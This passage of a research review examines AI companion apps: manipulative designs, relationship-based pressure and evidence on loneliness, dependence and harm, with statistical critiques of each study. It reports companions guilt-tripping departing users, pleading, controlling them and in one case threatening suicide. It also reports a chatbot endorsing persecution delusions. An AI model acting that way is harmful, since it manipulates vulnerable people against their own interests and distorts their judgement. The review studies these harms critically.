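### Pressure in the rest of the app

Apps can also pressure users at points other than the goodbye. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five whole apps, from signing up to cancelling a subscription. The apps were Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, of which only Replika was also in the farewell audit. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script as a new user of each app, and pairs of colleagues then independently marked what they saw in the recordings.

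Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab counted 276 dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The lab's policy briefing *AI Companions* (2026) gives the same total, but it describes the same study, so it does not confirm the number independently.

Of the 276, 87 involved unclear, missing or misleading information, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory. Another 100 involved how an app presents choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. The remaining 89 fitted neither group and included frequent pop-up advertisements. A shopping app could use many of these sales tricks too, so the total does not measure emotional pressure. The total also depends on how many screens an app has. The annotators disagreed about 23 cases, often over whether ordinary marketing had become manipulative.

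Some companion apps use the relationship itself to encourage use and spending. Linky, Paradot and Replika award levels for the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Replika shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens and has it react happily when the user buys it something. In Paradot, a user who clicked to see the memories her companion was supposedly forming would see an offer to upgrade instead.

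The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!", Linky's included "Why would you do that?", and Replika's included a request for the reason. HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but ended with the character walking away, while Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single messages, so they show what each app can produce but not how often it does so.

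### Pressure in longer relationships

Both audits used new accounts, so neither shows how a companion treats someone who has used it for months. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* comes closer. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The excerpts preserve the chatbots' actual words, although participants chose which ones to share.

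The study describes "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which are designs that exploit people's impulse "to build and tend relationships" so that they act in the product's interest rather than their own. One woman's companion would angrily block her after an argument. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. Another woman said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, no matter how often she swore that she did. When a third tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened to kill itself.

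Most of the pressure was less dramatic. Participants said their companions ended every message with a question, which left no natural place to stop. Some companions also moved the relationship forward by proposing marriage or turning ordinary conversation sexual, and two women said theirs carried on after being told to stop.

The evidence is mixed. When one participant said she would like to go out and meet people, her AI agreed that it might be good for her, but added that she would always have her companion. Several participants were still happy in their relationships. The researchers recruited through online communities and approached people who posted publicly about their companions, so the sample probably favours intense experiences. Sixteen interviews can show that a pattern exists and how it feels, but not how common it is.

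The interviews suggest that the Jessie experiment missed the effect of guilt. Guilt played no part in the experiment, as the researchers had expected after such a brief acquaintance. But *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes Replika users who felt "guilt and shame" about deleting or neglecting a companion, and cites a report of companions that responded by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. A plea that only irritates a new user may keep someone who feels responsible for the character from leaving.

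### What Replika users posted

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted, mostly as screenshots, on a Reddit forum about Replika between 2017 and 2023. They sorted the harmful behaviour into six categories, shown here as shares of the harmful cases.

| Category | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
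| Breaches of the relationship (disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity) | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

The taxonomy also gives the chatbot one of four roles, based on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. For example, a chatbot that insults its user is a "perpetrator", while one that endorses a user's plan to hurt themselves is an "enabler".

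Emotional pressure falls mainly into two categories, control (6.2 per cent of harmful cases) and manipulation (3.5 per cent). In one example of control, Replika told a user to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me". In an example of manipulation, a user could not afford to buy her companion a necklace, and the companion then asked for one.

These percentages describe the conversations people chose to post, and people tend to post what is shocking, funny or upsetting. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations were manipulative, and users posted one in ten of those but one in a thousand of the rest. The forum would receive 100 manipulative conversations and 999 others, so manipulation would make up 9 per cent of the posts but only 0.1 per cent of the conversations. Some users also provoked the behaviour, for example by handing Replika an imaginary gun to see what it would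 do.

Another weakness of the count is that GPT-4o coded all but 2,000 of the excerpts. The two people who coded those 2,000 found harm in 23 per cent, but the overall figure is 29 per cent, so GPT-4o may have labelled excerpts harmful more readily than they did.

Comparisons within the collection are a little safer, and one gives some reason to doubt that Replika was designed to cling to its users. Disregard made up 13.2 per cent of harmful cases, more than control and manipulation together. When one user wanted to talk about her feelings, Replika answered, "Your feelings? Nah, I'd rather not." A company trying to keep its users is unlikely to have wanted that reply. It looks more like the failure of a weak model, and most of these conversations predate today's much more capable models.

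### Design, training or imitation

De Freitas and his colleagues leave open how the farewell tactics arise. A company might write them into the model's instructions, or training might reward them. The model might also be imitating the way people talk.

Deliberate design is easiest to establish in features outside the conversation. A language model doesn't set up a paywall, a relationship score or a daily reward, so someone at the company chose to include them. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 cases in which an app presented its character as human. Of these, 67 were in the interface and another 84 were in text or pictures that the model had generated, where the cause is harder to identify.

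The AI Accountability Lab argues that including known dark patterns is "a sufficient indicator of the designer's intent". This goes further than the study supports, because the study defined a dark pattern by its effect on users, regardless of intent. Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*, summarises an argument by Raedler, Swaroop and Pan that is more defensible because it doesn't depend on what the designers wanted. They call the harms "foreseeable and preventable consequences of design choices".

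The farewell study gives some reason to doubt that training rewarded long sessions. Such training should have taught the apps to favour the tactics that prolong conversations most, but the two most common tactics kept people for the shortest time, and the most effective one appeared in only 16 per cent of manipulative replies. This evidence is limited because the effectiveness ranking comes from people who had just met Jessie, and "I need you" may work much better on a devoted user.

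Imitation plausibly explains many of the rest. On Character.AI, users write the characters, and the one that threatened suicide was based on a mentally ill character from a book. The company still decides whether to check what its characters say when someone leaves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that short design cycles may keep designers from seeing the later stages of a relationship. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no major platform has deliberately designed how such a relationship should end. Companies may have given the subject little thought, or they may prefer that users stay.

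Outsiders could test the imitation theory by giving an openly available model the same character descriptions, without the company's other instructions, and saying goodbye to it a few hundred times. If its replies included pleas to stay as often as the apps' replies do, the pleas could have arisen without the company asking for them.

Access to the companies' files could resolve the remaining questions. System prompts would show whether staff told characters to resist goodbyes. Training records would show whether training rewarded longer sessions, and whether pleading became more common as it went on. The most incriminating evidence would be a real trial like the hypothetical one described earlier, in which a company measured the trouble its characters' pleas caused and kept the pleas.

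### The same behaviour in general assistants

The farewell audit covered only companion apps, so it gives no rate for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But six of the 16 people in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had their relationship with a general assistant, and some faced the same kind of pressure. When one man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. When another man told Grok, which was playing his girlfriend, that he felt better, it asked him to say more.

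These users were in a romance with the chatbot, and jealous or needy partners are common in romance stories. ChatGPT is much less likely to tell someone who asks it to fix a spreadsheet that it will be lonely without him. The role a chatbot plays may therefore matter more than whether a company sells it as a companion or an assistant.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to look for milder pressure in all kinds of chatbots. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) classify any output that steers users towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction" as a dark pattern. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Karpas that the patterns she studies include creating a sense of intimacy to keep users engaged longer.

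In everyday use, pressure to stay most likely takes the form of an offer at the end of an answer, such as "Shall I turn this into a table?" These offers are hard to classify because the same wording might save the user time or only keep her there longer.

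## Whether intimate use leaves people better or worse off

Pressure to keep using a chatbot would matter less if continued use did people good. A conversation with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, but the effects of months of such conversations are less clear. Randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, provide the strongest evidence, but most have lasted a month or less and few of their participants were attached to a companion. Surveys and interviews reach attached users but can't show what effects the companion had on them.

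### Relief for an evening

Julian De Freitas, who worked on the farewell audit, and his colleagues tested whether AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). People rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after spending 15 minutes on one of several activities.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
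| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person online | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot clearly did better than sitting alone, which made people lonelier. Its lead over YouTube was only 3.7 points, which could be chance in groups this small. The chatbot also matched the human partner, but that partner was a stranger from the same recruitment site, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot works as well as a friend. The researchers recruited 601 people and excluded 305 for failing a confusing question about the survey, but the results held when they put those people back in.

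In a second experiment, the team assigned 406 people to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and 420 to only answer questions. About 23 per cent of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the question-only group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the benefit at both lengths as temporary and attributes it to "feeling heard". The same review cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may explain part of the difference.

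### A month of daily conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained at the end, partly because the researchers excluded people who skipped tasks.

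On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. The differences between the assigned groups were also tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people given personal topics ended 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own, but they were a little less dependent on the chatbot. People who talked to the chatbot by voice ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed.

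The voice result is less reliable than it looks because the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent with the chatbot. Being assigned a voice chatbot led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a difference or hide one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a warmer chatbot benefits people more. The researchers made five versions of an open-weight Meta model using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers asked each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks,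 and 89 per cent finished.

Much of the warmer versions' extra appeal wore off. At the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Attachment lasted longer. People with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.

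Extra warmth did not measurably improve emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These results rule out all but a small benefit or harm from a month of extra warmth. They don't rule out a larger effect from having a chatbot at all, since every group had one.

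People assigned to talk to the model about their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than those assigned to debate British policy with it. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who talked to the model only once. Relative to them, the policy group improved and the emotional group did not, which suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm. But people were not randomly assigned to the single-session study, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

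The most worrying result is that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less over the month, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warmer versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. Some people will have shown this pattern by chance, because the researchers measured wanting only once a week. Chance wouldn't easily explain a difference between randomly assigned groups. The pattern is a warning sign, but it isn't enough to diagnose addiction.

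*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a six-week trial from 2026, tested Flourish, the well-being app that produced no manipulative replies in the farewell audit. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 SD. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, slightly faster among those with the app. The trial shows that a chatbot can help, but an app designed to improve well-being may differ a great deal from one that sells romantic companionship, so the result is weak evidence of how companion apps usually affect people.

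### Why the heaviest users can be the loneliest

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. For each extra standard deviation of daily use, loneliness was 0.03 points higher and dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.10 points higher. The extra time may not have caused these differences, because lonely people may choose to talk for longer.

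Suppose 100 people score 70 out of 100 for loneliness and another 100 score 30. A companion app lowers the score of anyone who uses it heavily by 5 points. Eighty of the lonelier people become heavy users, but only 20 of the others do. The heavy users now average 57, because 80 of them score 65 and 20 score 25. Everyone else averages 38. Heavy users are on average 19 points lonelier than the rest, although the app made each of them less lonely.

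Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much but not all of this problem. Joan and a neighbour might begin the month equally lonely, but in the second week Joan's sister stops speaking to her. Joan starts talking to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day instead of five, and she ends the month lonelier than her neighbour. The analysis would link her loneliness to her chatbot use, even though the quarrel caused both.

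Researchers randomly assigned each participant a voice and topic, but participants chose how long to talk. A better-designed trial could have the same weakness. If researchers gave a companion app to 1,000 people and withheld it from another 1,000, they could measure the effect of having the app, but comparing heavy and light users within the first group would not show the effect of hours of use. To measure that, they would have to assign the hours, for example by setting random daily limits.

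The trial also involved very little use by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Character.AI's users have averaged about two hours a day.

### Whether chatbots take the place of people

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. That group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported, while mood and general well-being did not measurably change. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

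This study is the best evidence that chatbots can make people lonelier, but it mostly concerns practical use. Only 3 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Intimate use might displace more human contact than practical use does, because it meets the same need as a friend. It might displace less if people mainly turn to a companion chatbot on evenings they would have spent alone.

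The result has other weaknesses. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel better without AI. To join, they had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people most attached to it. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. When an observed effect is much smaller than the trial was designed to detect, and is only just statistically significant, the true effect is often smaller still.

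Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adults who used the companion app Character.AI by choice, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the other 63 per cent had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

People who had used the app intensively at first tended to use it more for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason for using it. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These links were weak, and the path from early use through later use to well-being was only 0.02 or 0.03 SD. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced time with friends or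 people who had lost friends turned to the chatbot.

A chatbot could also gradually displace people by changing whom users want to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger, then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute chat with one or the other. The AI got better ratings than the stranger only among people who had wanted an AI. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. The shift occurred whichever partner people had originally wanted.

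Shi and colleagues also found that, over 28 days, participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial shifted their preferences away from people and towards AI, but only when their conversations were personal. A change in stated preferences doesn't show that anyone lost a friendship. Still, the finding is consistent with AI slowly displacing human relationships, which a month-long trial of loneliness would miss.

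The ratings are also relevant to deciding who should be offered an AI companion. Enthusiasts' reviews may overstate how much a reluctant user would benefit from the same app. A man who wants a visitor but is given a chatbot is in the group that saw no clear advantage in the AI.

### What users report

Trials measure averages over a few weeks on questions that researchers chose, and users describe things those questions leave out. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which people said that companions validated their feelings and let them rehearse social situations. But when the same researchers analysed companion users' social media posts, they found that several kinds of distress had become more common. The same person could feel supported each evening while her life gets worse.

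Some users report serious benefits. In a 2024 survey of students who used Replika, 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey can't show what would have happened without Replika, but anyone who accepts users' accounts of harm has reason to take these accounts seriously too.

Other users say they can't stop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive use. They trace the attraction to what they call the "AI Genie": users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. They distinguish three types:

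- Escapist roleplay, in which people lose themselves in stories that they act out with a chatbot.
- The pseudosocial companion, in which people depend on a chatbot as a friend or partner.
- The epistemic rabbit hole, in which people keep asking questions and following up the answers.

Only the second type is synthetic intimacy in the full sense, though sexual content appeared in several cases. The remedies that people found useful for quitting differed by type. Shen and colleagues suggest that replacing the habit with another activity may work better for role-players. Someone who misses inventing stories might write fiction, but that would do little for someone who misses a partner. People who quit can also face an emotional appeal. In 2025, Character.AI told people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", among other things.

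The posts describe relapses and conflict with other parts of life, which are recognised signs of behavioural addiction. Critics say there is little evidence of real consequences, and these posts provide some. But the researchers searched for posts about addiction, and the users had diagnosed themselves. The study therefore shows that some people feel they have lost control. It doesn't show how many have, or whether a clinician would agree.

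In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) found similar themes in an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users. Some used the chatbot compulsively, some used it in place of human support, and some acted out past traumas with it. Others felt that the relationship had grown. Unlike Replika users, many Character.AI users arrive already attached to a fictional character, who can now answer them. The themes show the range of users' experiences but not how common each one is.

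*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* sets out hypotheses, which it describes as speculative, about how particular features of a companion might lead to harm. One is that relationships with AI have no natural end, so users may feel bound to care for a companion indefinitely. Another is that a companion that seems anxious or in need of protection may draw people away from their friends. The paper counts a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it, or than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. An app that leaves its users no lonelier than before could therefore still be harmful if it makes them jealous or ashamed in ways that a better design would have avoided.

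### Losing a companion

A company can change or withdraw a companion overnight. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role play, and some users said their partner had turned cold or become someone else. The company restored the feature for existing customers the following month. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought the old model back for paying users within days because so many people objected. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

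The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that such feelings aren't confined to a few devoted users. In it, ordinary adults spent a few minutes a day with a research chatbot. Their sadness at parting rose most in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once.

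Grief is a harm whether or not the relationship was good for the person. To learn whether users were better off with the companion, researchers would need measurements of their well-being from before the change and from some months after it, along with the same measurements for similar users whose companion stayed the same. *Disrupted Companionship* suggests that the effects will vary with the kind of relationship and how the company handles the change. A user who had a month's warning may recover faster than one who had none.

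### Which adults seem to gain or lose

Adults who want to talk to an AI, and would otherwise spend the evening alone, probably get some relief from it. An app designed for well-being may have a small benefit that lasts longer. For the average adult, several weeks of short daily conversations seem to do little good or harm.

The signs of harm come mostly from people who were already vulnerable or already used chatbots heavily. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended the month lonelier, and those who had used companion apps before ended it more dependent on the chatbot. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness most among those who had used ChatGPT longest, while their daily minutes of use made no difference.

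These patterns are at most suggestive, because Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot and so can't tell whether people who attach easily would have become lonelier anyway. The people with most to gain may also be most at risk, since isolation makes a companion more welcome and leaves fewer friends to notice excessive use.

### Adolescents

None of this evidence settles the question for adolescents. The trials by Fang and by Kirk and their colleagues and the year-long study of Character.AI enrolled only adults, and the Flourish trial enrolled university students. Evidence on younger users comes mainly from surveys and forums. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12 per cent had used companions for emotional or mental-health support. A study that Shen and colleagues cite found that teenagers first went to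 Character.AI mainly to get emotional support and to be creative.

The effects may differ for adolescents because they are still working out who they are and what to expect from other people. Bhat notes that role play with other people can help by letting them try out identities safely. An AI character offers the same freedom but has no needs of its own, so a teenager who practises on it may learn little about compromise or consent. This argument rests on how adolescents usually develop, and no trial has measured the effect. A shy teenager might equally gain the confidence to talk to classmates.

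Caution about adolescents therefore rests more on the stakes and on how little is known than on any measured average harm. Researchers can't ethically assign adolescents at random to use a romantic companion. But because Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for under-18s, they could compare users just below the age limit with users just above it, who are alike in most other ways. Some children give false ages, and turning 18 changes other things too, but this comparison would still be better than another survey.

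### A year with and without a companion

A trial that answered the question for adults would last at least a year and enroll people who want an AI companion. One group would get the companion immediately and a second after the trial ended. A third could get regular calls from a volunteer, so that the app is compared with another form of company as well as with nothing. Researchers would follow everyone, including those who stopped using the app, and record how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with other people.

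To isolate the effect of hours, the researchers would also give some users a random daily limit. Suppose users with a limit average 20 minutes a day, users without one average 80, and those with the limit end the year 0.06 SD less lonely. Each extra hour a day would then add 0.06 SD of loneliness, if the limit affected loneliness only by reducing time on the app. If being cut off mid-conversation frustrated users, that condition would fail, so researchers would have to ask about it.

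A trial would need about 1,570 people to finish in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between them. If it lost the same share of participants as Zhang and colleagues did, it would have to start with about 4,200 in each group. The results should include how many people became much lonelier or much less lonely, because an average can hide both.

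## How many people are seriously harmed

The trials of well-being followed at most a few thousand people each, so they could easily miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Surveys give a fair idea of how many people use chatbots for company, and companies have published rough estimates of how many show signs of trouble while using them. Neither figure measures how many people are worse off because of chatbots, and nobody can yet say how many people they have seriously harmed.

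### Who uses AI for company

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least 26 of the 33 per cent with an AI companion also had a close friend. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the AI or the AI had made them lonelier.

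Other surveys give very different figures, largely because they count different things. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once by spring 2025. Common Sense Media (2025) told respondents that companions are "like digital friends or characters", unlike assistants that mainly answer questions. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, cited in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, thinks the figure may be slightly too high if some teenagers counted any chatbot. Only about one in three of the teenagers had used a companion for social interaction or relationships, which is close to Gallup's figure.

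In the United Kingdom, four in five people aged 18 to 24 have interacted with an AI companion, according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025). Roughly half of those, or about 40 per cent of the age group, are regular users. One in ten young people reported intimate or sexual interactions with a companion.

Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) counts any American adult who has used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes, whichever app they used, and finds that 27 per cent of adults who use the internet qualify. If about 250 million American adults are online, that is nearly 70 million people. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* adds that 24 per cent of these users would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters, and 11 per cent would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family. The 11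 per cent would be about 7 million people. Some of them may be in trouble, and others may just find their friends or family less interesting to talk to.

Surveys that ask about personal conversations without mentioning companions also find high numbers. Nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that 42.8 per cent of respondents use AI for emotional support or personal issues at least weekly. That survey covered about 1,058 people in 70 countries, or about 15 per country, so it is a poor guide to any one country.

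The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) puts the share at nearly three-quarters by age 13. This survey counted chatbots and companions together, so a child who once asked ChatGPT a question counts the same as one in a romantic relationship with an AI.

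A separate survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, published by Common Sense Media (2026) in June, found that 86 per cent used AI and nearly a quarter did so every day. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the users, and 42 per cent of the daily users, said they would find it hard to stay away from AI. The 20 per cent of users amount to about 17 per cent of all the children surveyed. Their answers may reflect dependence on a companion, but a child who relies on AI for homework could give the same answer.

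None of these surveys measures what percentage of users come to harm. Campaigners sometimes argue from the number of users instead. The 2025 report on American teenagers correctly said that, with so many users, harm to even a small percentage would mean significant numbers of vulnerable young people, according to Digital Journal. It also found that 34 per cent of teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, but that covers anything from an awkward joke to a threat.

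### How many users show signs of trouble

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
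|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap. The total is between 1.2 million, if the largest group includes everyone in the other groups, and about 3 million, if nobody is counted twice.

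Weekly rates don't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people wrote about suicide every week, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million, but if half of each week's group were new, it would be more than 30 million. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed, so multiplying the old rates by a newer user count would be guesswork.

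News reports sometimes drop the qualifications. For example, City AM's article *ChatGPT* reported that 0.15 per cent of users had "routine" suicidal thoughts or relied on the service too much, but OpenAI had counted people with at least one such conversation in a week.

Some people write to ChatGPT because they are already in despair, so the figures for psychosis and suicide don't show how much distress ChatGPT causes. The figure for emotional attachment comes closer to measuring the chatbot's effect, since attachment to ChatGPT couldn't exist without it. But OpenAI was looking for potential signs that this attachment had come at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and a chat log contains little about the person's life outside the chat.

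ChatGPT's replies matter more for judging harm than what users write. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced the number of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in difficult conversations about psychosis and suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those about emotional reliance. It did not say how common such replies had been in ordinary use. If 10 per cent of replies had fallen short before the update, a 65 per cent reduction would leave 3.5 per cent, but if only 1 per cent had, it would leave about 0.35 per cent.

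OpenAI published scores on test conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. In those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the earlier GPT-5 met the company's standards 27 per cent of the time and the updated one 92 per cent. These scores reveal a serious weakness in a model that people were already using, but they don't measure how often it gave users bad replies. The clinicians who helped OpenAI judge the replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

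### Why rare conditions are hard to count

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease. False alarms can outnumber real cases, as they can when scanning chats for violent plans, and they also distort the count. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are having a psychotic episode, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 real cases and 999 false ones, for a total almost twice the true number.

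The detector correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 people having an episode. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,000, which is 999 false alarms. A company that counted the flags would report 1,899 cases, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of them would be false alarms. It would report 1,000 cases even if nobody were having an episode.

The company can correct the count if it knows the detector's error rates:

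true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1 per cent, which is the true rate. But the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the detector flags 0.15 per cent of healthy users and the company still assumes 0.1 per cent, the corrected estimate will be about 1,560 cases instead of 1,000.

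Checking the detector is also laborious. Clinicians could read the chats of a few hundred flagged users and learn fairly quickly that about 47 per cent of the flags were right. Missed cases are much harder to find, because clinicians would have to read the chats of about 10,000 unflagged users to expect to find one.

OpenAI's announcement says the company has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no error rates for its detectors. The true number of people in crisis could therefore be well below the published estimates, or above them if the detectors miss many people who express distress indirectly.

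### Conversations that distort people's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at what the chatbot did as well as what the user said. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values. For example, a user might come to believe that colleagues are stalking him, let Claude decide whether he is a good person, or send his girlfriend messages that Claude wrote and later regret it.

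The researchers mainly measured a conversation's potential to have such an effect, because a transcript rarely shows what someone really values. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In some of them, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". The severe category also includes fabricated information, so the figure isn't a count of delusions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

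The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). These are the closest published figures to a count of people affected by what a chatbot told them. Some users had sent messages Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

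Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and say so. But false alarms could make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for 300 of the 720 cases. Its ratings were usually within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level could mean a moderate case is rated severe.

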